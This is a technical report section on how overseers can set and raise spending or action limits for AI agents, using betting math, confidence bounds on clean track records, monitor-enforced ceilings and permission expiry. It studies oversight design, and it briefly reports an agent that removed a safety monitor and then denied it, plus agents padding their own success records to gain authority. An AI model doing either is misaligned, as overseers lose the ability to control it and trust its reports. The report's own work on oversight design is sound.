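The amount of data can still change the posterior mean, and in one case it does so exactly as the proposal requires. Suppose a bettor has won 60% of past bets at even odds. If the bettor treats this sample figure as the true win probability (a *plug-in estimate*), the Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll regardless of the number of past bets.

A Bayesian bettor might start with a prior called Beta(10, 10), which is worth 20 imaginary bets, half of them won. After n real bets, the posterior mean is (10 + 0.6n)/(20 + n). If Z is n/(n + 20), this equals

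Z × 60% + (1 − Z) × 50%.

The stake is twice this figure minus one. The 50% part cancels out, leaving Z × 20%, so the stake grows in proportion to Z, the actuaries' credibility factor. After 10 bets, Z is 1/3 and the stake is 6.7% of wealth. After 1,000 bets, Z is 0.98 and the stake is 19.6%.

This works because the prior mean is 50%, which at even odds is exactly the point where a bet isn't worth making. Other priors, each also worth 20 imaginary bets, give different results for the same 60% record:

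| Past bets | Prior mean 40% | Prior mean 50% | Prior mean 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No bet | No bet | 40% |
| 10 | No bet | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 19.2% | 19.6% | 20.4% |

With a prior mean of 70%, the bettor stakes more when there is less data. Thin data pulls the stake towards what the bettor would stake on the prior alone, which is zero only if a typical bet isn't worth taking. Most warranty claims are valid, so paying small ones might well be the right choice under a sensible prior. In that case, multiplying the agent's limit by Z would be a mistake.

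### Estimates taken at face value

One way to defend a limit is to argue that real agents lack sound posterior estimates. A bettor who wins ten bets out of ten has a plug-in estimate of 100%, and under the Kelly formula would stake everything. If the true chance of winning is 60%, about one bettor in 165 will start with such a streak, and the first loss after it will ruin them. With the Beta(10, 10) prior, the Kelly stake after the same streak would be 33%.

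Less extreme errors are also expensive. Suppose a bet at even odds has a 55% chance of winning, and a bettor thinks the chance is 65%. The bettor is right that the bet is favourable, but stakes 30% of their wealth instead of 10%. Their wealth shrinks by about 1.6% per bet in the long run, and typically by about 80% over 100 bets.

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, showed that bettors who use plug-in estimates should reduce their stakes. Their method holds the true probability fixed, lets the estimate vary around it, and finds the multiple of the Kelly stake with the best expected result. Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, reproduces the calculation for a true probability of 70% at even odds. The best multiple is about a half when the estimate's standard deviation is 20 percentage points, and rises to nearly one when it is 5 points.

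An approximation explains these figures. Growth is roughly the stake times the average profit per dollar, minus half the square of the stake. Random errors in the estimate leave the average stake unchanged but raise the average of its square, so they reduce growth. The best multiple is e²/(e² + σ²), where e is the true probability minus the break-even probability and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate. When e and σ are both 20 percentage points, the best multiple is one half.

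The reduced stakes did better than the raw Kelly stakes in Baker and McHale's simulations and on real tennis betting data. Grady and colleagues describe how the professional gambler Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, also staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount to make estimation errors less costly. According to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, most implementations of the Kelly rule do the same.

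But a plug-in estimate is a poor one, and the obvious remedy is to improve it. In *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators* (2012), Rising and Wyner consider an investor who approximates the Kelly rule using average past returns. They prove that investing a fraction of the recommended amount is identical to investing the full amount after pulling the average return towards the interest rate on a safe asset. In 1,000 simulated trials with 25 stocks each, investors who improved their estimates of average returns lost far less growth than investors who used raw averages, even though those using raw averages knew exactly how the stocks varied together. Rising and Wyner conclude that betting a fraction of Kelly works mainly because it reduces estimation error, not because it reduces risk.

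Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, likewise treats reducing the stake and using the Bayesian estimate as a single decision. Making both adjustments corrects for the same problem twice. In the example with 10 past bets, the Bayesian estimate already lowers the stake from 20% to 6.7%. Multiplying by Z again would lower it to 2.2% and reduce the bettor's expected growth by about 44%.

A limit could still make sense for an agent that doesn't correct its own estimates, and there is some evidence that language models correct theirs poorly. Grady and colleagues gave models a bankroll, detailed match data and the bookmakers' odds for the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and several were ruined in some runs. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average loss of 8%. Only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%,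 so losing money doesn't by itself show that a model staked badly. But Grady and colleagues also examined the models' behavior and found that they allowed poorly for errors in their estimates.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared how four agents sized their bets. The correlation between stake and stated confidence was 0.85 for Grok and a little over 0.5 for Gemini and ChatGPT, although Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a possible $100. For Claude it was −0.20, because it staked more on low-confidence bets against the market. Claude was also the only agent to lose money overall. A limit that relies on agents staking less when they are unsure would have failed for at least Claude.

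### The dispute over "Never Go Full Kelly"

Morse's notes draw on a forum post, "Never Go Full Kelly", which led to a long argument about whether uncertainty over a probability is a further reason to bet less. One side relied on Baker and McHale's result to argue that any such uncertainty should reduce the stake below the Kelly amount. The other side replied that a bettor's considered probability of 60% already accounts for any doubts about the true frequency. On this view, those doubts affect how far the bettor should revise the figure after the next result, but not the chance of winning the next bet.

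Baker and McHale fix the true probability and average over the estimates a bettor might have reached, whereas the critic fixes the estimate and averages over the possible true probabilities. The critic's calculation fits a real bettor's position better, because the bettor knows the estimate but not the true probability. With a sound prior, this calculation recommends the full Kelly stake. Morse is also uneasy with Baker and McHale's method, which seems to him neither properly Bayesian nor properly frequentist.

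Part of the argument concerned a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, the chance of heads is 50%. When a bet on heads pays two to one, the Kelly formula then recommends staking a quarter of one's wealth. The defender of smaller stakes wouldn't bet at all, and most people would probably sympathise. But a likely reason to refuse is adverse selection, the risk that whoever offers such odds knows something about the coin. That risk would worry even someone who had seen the coin land a thousand times, if the other party could have swapped it.

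Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, describe a case in which uncertainty matters because of who takes the other side of the bet. A bookmaker faces gamblers whose opinions are right on average, and sets one price for betting on an event and another for betting against it. As the typical error in the bookmaker's estimate grows, the best gap between the two prices widens, until it is twice as wide as with no error.

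The critic seems right about a bettor with a sound prior and no informed opponent, and Baker and McHale are right about a bettor who trusts raw frequencies. The critic also conceded that full Kelly stakes seem too high in practice, for whatever reason. How much to reduce them is harder to settle, because *Modified Kelly Criteria* derives several stakes for an unknown probability and finds that they can differ markedly depending on how one scores the errors.

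### Choosing the most promising option

In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler gave the name "optimizer's curse" to an agent's tendency to overrate the options it picks, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose three suppliers make equally good door seals, and the agent's estimate of each supplier's quality has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The supplier with the highest estimate will on average be 0.85 points worse than its estimate. The gap is about two points with 30 suppliers, according to a passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

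The gap narrows when the options really differ, but more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for the case where the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart. The best option still ranks first 73% of the time.

In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse makes valuations too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make decisions bad. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and the agent has no other information, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The ranking goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others.

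A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. The labels on the other nine may be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest is 60. Each of the nine actually holds 45 coins. Someone who trusts the labels would choose the box marked 60 and get five fewer coins than the box marked 50 holds. An agent choosing between one well-known supplier and nine obscure ones faces a similar choice.

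Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards a prior before comparing the options. In the simplest case, the weight on an option's own estimate is the actuaries' credibility factor, so noisy estimates move further than precise ones. After this adjustment, the winning option is no longer overrated on average. If the agent already makes this adjustment, the optimizer's curse gives no additional reason to limit the size of its actions.

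*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the remedy's guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. An overseer also may not know how many options an agent considered. A supplier picked from 300 has a more inflated raw estimate, on average, than one picked from three, although the two files might look identical. Li accounts for this kind of search by capping the stake, and the cap falls from the full Kelly stake to half of it as the search uses up the information that the data can provide.

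### A prior that the overseer doesn't trust

The argument against evidence limits assumes a sound prior, but the person who sets the limit may have no way to check the agent's. Suppose the agent starts out believing that only 5% of claims are invalid, and gives this belief as much weight as 100 past claims. The manufacturer would have started from 25%. If a quarter of the actual claims are invalid, the agent's estimate depends on how many there have been:

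| Past claims | Agent's estimate | Largest payment it would make without a $40 review |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.1% | $560 |
| 100 | 15.0% | $267 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | $173 |
| 20,000 | 24.9% | $161 |

By the manufacturer's calculation, the right figure is $160 in every row. With 20,000 claims, the disagreement about the prior changes the agent's figure by about a dollar. With 12, the agent would pay claims more than three times as large as the manufacturer thinks wise. A limit that starts strict and loosens as data accumulate would restrain the agent most when its prior has the most influence.

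If the manufacturer has a better prior, it could give that prior to the agent if the agent were a statistical program that stores its prior as two numbers. But a language model's starting beliefs come from its training, and nobody can reliably read or replace them. The manufacturer could tell the model to assume a rate of 25%, but would still need a way to check that the model's decisions followed from that rate.

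A more serious difficulty is that the agent may be right, perhaps because it has good reason to think that professional kitchens rarely send invalid claims. If its 7.1% is the better estimate, paying a $300 claim has an expected loss of about $21, and sending it to a handler wastes $19. A payment limit also guards only against priors that are too optimistic. It won't stop an agent with a prior that is too pessimistic from referring too many claims to the handler.

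### Ruin and shared mistakes

The possibility of ruin is a strong reason to limit what an agent can do, but not necessarily a reason to link the limit to evidence. If one wrong payment of $1 million would bankrupt the manufacturer, and the chance of a mistake is 25% for each product, the manufacturer should forbid such payments for both, which a fixed ceiling would do.

Evidence matters much more when failures are rare, because it then changes the estimate itself. Suppose an agent has never wrongly deleted a file and starts with a uniform prior over error rates. The estimated chance that its next deletion is a mistake is 1 in 14 after 12 deletions and 1 in 20,002 after 20,000. If a review costs $40, the expected-cost rule would let the agent risk $560 on a deletion in the first case and about $800,000 in the second. This difference comes entirely from the posterior mean, so it is compatible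 with the argument against evidence limits.

However, the $800,000 figure deserves little trust, because it depends on the flat prior and on the next deletion being like the previous 20,000. In most of their examples, Aldous and Bruss find that the loss from using a wrong probability grows with the square of the error, so small errors do little harm. But they exclude unlikely events with large consequences, where a tiny error in the probability can change the expected loss by a large factor. An actual ceiling should reflect how much the manufacturer can afford to lose.

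The amount of evidence matters in its own right when an agent takes many actions on the same estimate before learning how any of them turned out. Browne and Whitt's bettor sees each result before making the next bet. A warranty agent might not. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive in a week for a new product with the oven's record of 3 invalid claims out of 12, and for the appliance too. As before, the new product's prior is worth four imaginary claims, one of them invalid. The agent should expect 250 invalid claims among each thousand, but the number could vary far more for the new product:

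| | Appliance | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Expected invalid claims per 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 106 |
| Chance of more than 400 | Practically zero | About 9% |

If the true rate for the new product is 40%, it is 40% for every claim in the batch, so the errors don't cancel out. For the same reason, two heads in a row were more likely from the untossed coin than from the one with a long record. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) models a series of bets on one uncertain probability with the beta-binomial distribution, which includes the spread of the posterior. As the bettor becomes certain of the probability, this distribution approaches the ordinary binomial distribution for independent bets.

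The spread still wouldn't matter to a manufacturer that cared only about its average loss. It would matter if 400 wrong payments were more than twice as bad as 200, for example because the company would run out of cash. The limit should then apply to the total paid out on one estimate, not to each payment. With a limit of $100 per claim, the company could still lose more than $40,000 on 1,000 claims.

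### Disliking unknown odds

Some people would prefer to rely on the appliance's 25% even if they accepted every calculation so far. Daniel Ellsberg described this preference, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*, in 1961. In his example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, although they have no reason to think either colour is more likely to come from the second.

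Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned it into a formal rule in 1989. The decision-maker keeps a set of plausible priors instead of one, calculates the expected result of each action under every prior, and chooses the action whose worst expected result is best. Gärdenfors and Sahlin had proposed a similar rule in 1982 for Miss Julie and her tennis matches.

This rule does produce limits that rise with evidence. Suppose the manufacturer can't rule out any prior average between 5% and 45%, each with the weight of 100 claims. The oven's record and the appliance's both show 25%, but the worst-case estimate is 43% for the oven and 25.1% for the appliance. The most the agent may pay without review is therefore $93 for the oven and $159 for the appliance.

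The limit depends largely on the choice of priors. If the manufacturer also can't rule out a prior average of 90%, the oven's limit falls to $48. The rule also loses money if 25% is the best estimate, because sending a $120 oven claim for review then costs $10 more than paying it. Someone who is merely unsure which prior is right could average them into a single estimate, and then the argument against an evidence limit would apply again.

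Howard Raiffa objected to Ellsberg's preference. A person who dislikes the second urn can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, and the chance of winning is then exactly 50%, whatever the urn contains. This works only if the person can take either side of the bet. Baker and McHale's proof that bettors should always reduce their stakes depends on the same condition, as Morse notes. The warranty agent doesn't meet it, because the agent can pay a claim or refer it but can't profit from discovering that oven claims are worse than it estimated.

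### The premises that survive

Plug-in estimates and the optimizer's curse are good reasons to correct an agent's estimates. They justify a separate limit on action size only if the overseer can't get the agent to make the correction, or can't tell whether it has. This may often be the case with language models, but the limit would then be a substitute for better estimates, and the overseer should relax it if the agent's estimates improve.

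Distrust of the agent's prior is the best general reason for a limit on each action. It explains why the limit should be lower for the oven even when both estimates are 25%, and why the limit matters less as claims accumulate. The manufacturer can set the limit by calculating how high the error rate would be under the worst prior it takes seriously. An ambiguity-averse manufacturer would make the same calculation because it dislikes unknown odds in general, which is a legitimate preference but not one every organisation has to share. Doubt about the agent's prior is enough to justify the calculation without that preference.

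The risk of ruin is a reason to set a ceiling for every product, however much evidence there is. It is also a reason to set a lower cap on the total an agent commits to a thinly supported estimate before the results come in. Neither figure is the full limit multiplied by Z. That rule is right for a bettor who believes, before seeing the evidence, that a typical bet isn't worth making, but most warranty claims are worth paying.

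## Raising an agent's limit on its track record

If the manufacturer distrusts the agent's prior, it can look at the agent's track record instead. Suppose a handler checks every oven payment the agent proposes and logs whether it was right. A long record without mistakes seems like a good reason to let the agent pay more on its own, and a short calculation turns such a record into a limit without using a prior.

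### From clean trials to a dollar limit

Let ε be the agent's true failure rate, the share of its payments that are wrong. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − ε)^n. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of making ten correct payments in a row but only a 4% chance of making thirty. Thirty correct payments in a row are therefore good evidence against a 10% failure rate, but ten are not.

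The usual convention is to exclude any failure rate that would give a record this clean less than 5% of the time. The largest rate that remains is the solution of (1 − ε)^n = 0.05, which is

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Suppose a failure loses at most the amount paid, and the manufacturer will accept an expected loss of $1 per payment. The limit is then $1 divided by the largest failure rate that the record leaves open, or roughly n/3 dollars:

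| Clean payments | Largest failure rate not excluded | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | $4.50 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $10.50 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $101 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | $6,700 |

Thirty payments without a mistake support a limit of about $10, and 300 support about $100. One mistake among the 300 would lower the limit to about $64. Even if the agent had handled all 12 oven claims correctly, a $100 limit on ovens would allow an expected loss of up to $22 per payment.

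The 95% confidence level is a convention, and at 99%, 300 clean payments support only $66. The bound is also more pessimistic than an average. With a flat prior and a $40 review, the expected-cost rule let the agent risk $560 on a deletion after 12 clean ones, whereas the zero-failure bound would allow $181. Both limits grow as the record lengthens, but the one based on the bound stays roughly a third as large, because the bound falls as 3/n and the average as 1/n.

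### Ten clean approvals

Some systems let an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) apply the zero-failure bound to this rule. They work for Pheo, which sells software that approves or blocks agents' actions. This gives them a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

Ten clean approvals don't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Taneja and Weber point out that this isn't the chance that the next action fails, which would be 1 in 12 under a flat prior. They object that ten trials can't distinguish a flawless agent from one that gets a quarter of its actions wrong.

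They therefore start from the failure rate that an organisation will tolerate, and calculate how many clean runs would exclude anything higher. Their examples come from software development:

| Tolerated failure rate | Examples | Clean runs needed | Average approvals if a rejection resets the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reading files, writing documentation | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | Running ordinary commands | 59 | 392 |
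| 2% | Changing business logic, merging code | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | None assigned | 598 | 3,807 |

The figures in the last column are so high because one rejection resets the agent's count to zero. They are for an agent that fails exactly as often as the organisation tolerates. A more reliable agent would need fewer approvals. One that fails 1% of the time would need about 81, on average, to collect 59 clean runs in a row.

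Taneja and Weber think several hundred approvals may be bearable for frequent, low-stakes actions. For rarer ones, they see the calculation more as a record of what nobody can responsibly automate. At two oven claims a year, for example, 59 clean runs would take almost thirty years. They acknowledge that their own product still defaults to a flat threshold of ten.

The reset also gives a bad agent unlimited attempts. An agent that fails 10% of the time will eventually produce 59 clean trials in a row, after about 5,000 approval requests on average. By then the log will contain about 500 rejections, none of which the rule counts. The 95% confidence applies to a run of 59 trials chosen in advance, not to the first clean run in a long series. Taneja and Weber mention a Bayesian estimate that would avoid this by using the whole history, so that each rejection raises the estimated failure rate.

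### What a clean record leaves out

The agent's record may be clean because the handler catches its errors. Suppose 100 of the agent's 1,000 proposed payments are wrong and the handler stops 90 of them. Of the 910 payments that go out, 10 are wrong, a failure rate of 1.1%. If the manufacturer then raises the limit and the handler stops checking, the rate becomes 10%.

Counting rejections as failures helps, but it misses payments that the handler quietly corrected before approving. It also depends on the handler still reading carefully at the 300th approval. Taneja and Weber know of no way to recover the unsupervised failure rate from a log of approvals alone. The manufacturer could have the agent and a handler decide the same claims separately, then investigate where they differ. This would be a fairer test, though it costs $40 per claim.

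Correlation between payments also weakens the record. If the 300 clean payments went to 30 restaurants, ten to each, and the correlation within a restaurant is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 55 unrelated payments. The largest failure rate consistent with the record rises from 1% to about 5%, and the limit falls from about $100 to $19.

A manufacturer with many rare products will also raise some limits by luck. Suppose it sets a separate limit for each of 100 products, and the agent's true failure rate on each is 5%, the rate the test is meant to rule out. The agent will still pass on about five products, and the chance that it passes on at least one is 99.4%. To keep that chance at 5%, the agent would need 149 clean runs on each product instead of 59.

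Even if the bound on each payment is correct, the total expected loss grows with the number of payments. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 unattended actions will make five mistakes on average and has a 99.3% chance of making at least one. Likewise, an expected loss of $1 per payment adds up to $1,000 over 1,000 payments. If the manufacturer can afford to lose only $250 on those payments, it should accept an expected loss of 25 cents per payment, and 300 clean payments then support a limit of $25.

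The calculation's weakest assumption is that the failure rate doesn't depend on the amount. After 150,000 clean payments, the formula would allow a payment of $50,000, even if every payment so far had been for $10. But a $10 claim for a replacement knob may require only a receipt, while the agent may never have handled anything like a $50,000 claim for fire damage, which comes with an engineer's report, a lawyer's letter and a customer who has much more to gain from lying.

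Claims above the limit can still provide evidence if the agent records its proposed payment before a handler decides. The manufacturer could then raise the limit to a given amount based only on claims of about that size. There will rarely be enough very large claims to justify raising the limit to cover them.

### Pooling similar products

Combining records can shorten the wait. Suppose the manufacturer sells 20 rare machines, and the agent has made 15 clean payments on each. Each machine's record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% and supports a limit of $5.50. The combined record of 300 payments supports a limit of about $100 on every machine.

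This assumes that the agent fails equally often on all 20 machines. It might instead fail 15% of the time on one machine, whose manual it misreads, and never on the others. There would still be a 9% chance that its 15 payments for that machine were all correct, making the pooled record look perfect. A $100 limit would then allow an expected loss of up to $15 on each payment for that machine.

If the 20 machines generate equal numbers of claims, the average loss is still 75 cents per payment, within the tolerated dollar. Pooling does serious harm if claims on the bad machine become more common, for example because dishonest customers discover that the agent misreads that machine's manual. Pooling is therefore safer for routine errors than for errors that somebody can exploit.

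The actuaries' credibility formula is a compromise that gives each machine's own record more weight as that record grows. Suppose the other machines justify a prior equivalent to 100 payments with one mistake. After 15 correct payments on a new machine, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 115, or 0.9%. A mistake on the next payment raises it to 1.7%, which roughly halves the limit but doesn't erase the record. Taneja and Weber have so far kept separate counts for each resource, partly because an auditor can check a count by recounting.

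### A ceiling that performance can't move

All these calculations assume an accurate log, but an agent often writes much of its own record. The warranty agent might close a claim, note that the customer was satisfied, and so add a successful trial to the record that determines its limit. It could do this without intending to deceive, if it counts every closed claim as a success.

Zhang and Zhang guard against this with the ceiling described earlier. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can be reduced without further conditions, but increasing it requires evidence. A monitor outside the agent's control removes any authority above the ceiling, and only the user can change the ceiling, by granting new permission. If the ceiling is $2,000, the agent's limit stays at $2,000 after 20,000 clean payments, although the formula would allow $6,700.

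They prove that no action can then have an effect outside the ceiling. The proof has three steps. What the action does falls within what the agent requested, the request falls within the agent's current authority, and that authority falls within the ceiling. Each step needs an assumption. For example, the monitor has to check every action that matters, and a request mustn't understate what the action will do. If a faulty payment tool sends an $80 payment twice, the request understates the effect and the guarantee fails.

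When the agent can produce the evidence for its own promotion, the ceiling is the only guaranteed bound. Its record may still help in ordinary operation, but a manipulated agent could collect clean trials until it reached the ceiling. To guarantee a tighter bound, Zhang and Zhang require evidence that the agent can't create with its existing authority, such as an independent evaluation or a fresh human signature. The manufacturer should therefore choose a ceiling it would accept even if the record turned out to be worthless.

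For some actions that ceiling is zero. In Taneja and Weber's system, 13 of 33 classes of action never become automatic, however long the agent's record, because a clean record doesn't make a deleted file recoverable.

A good record also shouldn't make up for a failed check. If the agent can't confirm that a warranty is still valid, 300 earlier successes are no reason to pay. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compared two ways of combining warning signs on 174 constructed cases involving a coding agent. One rule added up weighted warnings and blocked an action if the total reached a threshold. The other required every mandatory check to pass. With example values for the weights and threshold, the additive rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked, because one serious warning often wasn't enough to reach the threshold.

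The two rules gave identical results once Zabolotnii lowered the threshold enough for any single warning to block an action. Neither rule helps when a check is missing. On 124 further cases, which another company's model wrote without access to the checks, the stricter rule let through 35 of 79 planted failures.

### When a record expires

A failure rate describes a particular agent doing a particular job. In Zhang and Zhang's scheme, the user decides at the start which later changes the permission will survive. Any other change suspends it before the next action, even if that action is small. They describe six overlapping kinds of change. The warranty examples here are invented:

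| What changes | Warranty example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model, memory or instructions | The developer replaces the underlying model | Test the agent again |
| Tools and access | The agent gains the ability to make bank transfers | Recalculate its authority |
| Delegation | A second agent starts to check photographs | Give the second agent narrower authority |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting payments to sending them | Grant authority for each phase separately |
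| Trusted content | The agent saves a line from a customer's letter as a standing rule | Trace the source and review large actions |
| Controls | Someone switches off the payment log | Stop until someone outside the agent's control approves |

When an agent moves from drafting to sending, its mistakes cost money immediately, and no handler reads the draft first. The change is easy to miss because the agent's software stays the same.

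It is hard to decide which changes to an agent should cancel its permission. If any change to its stored data did, a harmless new note in its memory would stop it from working. If only a change to its list of tools did, the manufacturer would miss a new model or a corrupted memory. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often either problem would occur.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a signed certificate of an agent's test results that expires after a set period. Any change to the agent's code, its model or the formal description of the industry's rules also voids the certificate, and it doesn't transfer to another agent. They haven't tested these design requirements.

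An agent qualifies for the certificate by passing at least 95% of its test scenarios, but the strength of that evidence again depends on how many scenarios there were. An agent that passes 19 of 20 and one that passes 950 of 1,000 both qualify, but the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22% for the first and only about 6% for the second. Tuan and Sanyal partly address this by requiring more scenarios for agents with more autonomy.

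Expiry is a much bigger problem for the oven than for the appliance. If the developer replaces the model every six months and two oven claims arrive each year, each version of the agent will handle about one claim before its record starts again. The manufacturer already knows the right answers to the 12 old claims, so it can have the new model decide them. This takes an afternoon and gives the new version some evidence of its own, but the test is limited to those 12 claims.

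Evidence can also stop applying even though the agent hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026) distinguishes evidence that is still valid from evidence that still applies. Suppose a company tested a trading agent in calm markets. After a crash, the test results are still accurate, but they are little help in predicting how the agent will trade now. The proposed system would then reduce the agent's position limits, require human approval or restrict it to recommendations. It could restore the agent's earlier authority once the evidence applies again.

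The warranty agent could be in the same position if customers started sending AI-generated photographs of burnt wiring. Its 300 correct payments wouldn't show that it can recognise the new fakes.

A limit may also fall while an approved action is waiting in a queue, so the proposal gives each state of the agent's authority a version number. If the system approves an order under version 41 and the trading limit then falls, creating version 42, it rejects the order and must reassess it. Zabolotnii similarly cancels a human approval if the context, the rules, the agent's components, or the input or output change before the action happens.

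A trading prototype with a simulated broker reduced and restored authority as intended, and it rejected outdated orders. The prototype doesn't establish that the method would work in other fields. The method also depends on someone noticing the change, and a new kind of fraud, for example, may go unnoticed for months.

### Limits the model sets for itself

Developers also try to train models to behave sensibly in unfamiliar situations, whatever limit the company sets. In their public guidance, Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on the model's judgement for this.

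When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that good judgement in novel situations requires broad principles rather than mechanical rule-following. In the constitution, Anthropic accepts that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules. It considers clear rules most useful when errors have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. A $9,000 oven claim could meet all three conditions. Anthropic reserves its own absolute rules, called "hard constraints", for a few especially high-stakes behaviours, so a company that wants a payment limit has to add its own.

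OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the previous one. Under the new version, a model should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative when necessary. It should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. It shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly.

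The revision moved the general principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of the Spec, which users can't override, to a level they can override. Mowshowitz regretted this, although it may make little practical difference. The change is a reason for the manufacturer not to rely on the principle as a fixed limit.

Written guidance also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

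The model's own caution is still useful, because a limit for a whole product line can't account for everything unusual about a claim. The agent might notice that an oven was installed on a ship, where salt air could have damaged the wiring, and refer an $80 claim that it has permission to pay. The manufacturer should encourage such referrals, but it shouldn't let the agent pay a claim above its limit just because the agent considers it familiar.

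## Limiting departures from a policy known to be safe

So far, this report has measured the size of an action by what it commits, such as the money paid or the number of customers reached. Researchers in reinforcement learning often instead limit how far an agent departs from a baseline policy that already gives acceptable results. By this measure, refunding $20 without a receipt is a larger step than paying a $9,000 oven claim if the manufacturer's claims handlers routinely pay such claims but never give refunds without a receipt.

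### Policies, states and counts

A *state* is the situation as the agent sees it when it decides, such as "claim for burnt wiring, under $500, with a receipt". An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as paying immediately or sending an engineer to inspect. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the handlers pay 10% of burnt-wiring claims immediately and inspect the rest. If the manufacturer is happy with the results, the handlers' policy can serve as the baseline.

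The *count* of an action in a state is the number of times it appears in the log. After 100 such claims, paying immediately would have a count of about 10 and inspecting a count of about 90.

A program can try to improve on the handlers using their log. It estimates how well each action has worked in each state, then shifts towards the actions with the best estimates. This is called *offline* reinforcement learning because the program learns from fixed records without trying anything new.

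Rarely used actions cause most of the errors. If the handlers paid only two claims immediately and both turned out to be valid, the program may learn to pay every claim immediately. This is another form of the optimizer's curse. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, found that such errors can occur even with very large datasets, because a log can contain thousands of records but only one or two examples of a particular action.

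*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that estimates for actions that are rare in the data can rely on extrapolation, and that the errors can spread to other estimates during learning. A common remedy is still to pull the new policy towards actions that the data support.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Between 2017 and 2019, Laroche and colleagues developed a rule called Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB). If an action's count in a state is below a threshold chosen by the user, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever action at or above the threshold has the highest estimated value.

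With a threshold of 10 and a log of 10 immediate payments and 90 inspections, the new policy could pay every burnt-wiring claim immediately if that looked better than inspecting. If the log held only 9 immediate payments, the new policy would have to keep the share of these claims it paid immediately at 10%.

Laroche and colleagues prove a limit, which holds with a chosen level of confidence, on how far the new policy can fall short of the baseline. The limit is a term proportional to one over the square root of the threshold, minus any improvement estimated from the log.

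A useful guarantee requires a very high threshold, even in an easy case with one state, two actions and no later consequences. If the manufacturer wants 90% confidence that the new policy will fall short by at most a tenth of the largest possible gain or loss on a claim, the formula requires about 14,000 examples of each action, ignoring any estimated improvement. The 20,000 appliance claims wouldn't be enough for both actions.

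Problems with many steps need far more data. With 100 states, four actions and lasting consequences, the same formula requires about 100 million examples of each action in each state. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) tightened the bound in *More for Less* but still needed more than 10 million, which they call infeasible in practice. Users therefore choose a much lower threshold, such as 10, at which the formula guarantees essentially nothing, so the evidence for SPIBB at these thresholds comes from tests.

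Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a simulated agent crossing a five-by-five grid, in which it sometimes moved in the wrong direction. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with different data. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies. SPIBB was at least as good as the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, with a slight exception when the threshold was low and the dataset contained only ten trips.

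They also tested a neural-network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter, estimating counts from the number of similar situations in the data. Ordinary learning did worse than the baseline on average and got the lowest possible score in its worst 10% of runs. SPIBB beat the baseline on average at thresholds of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, ordinary learning performed better on average and was safer than SPIBB, which was too cautious with small datasets.

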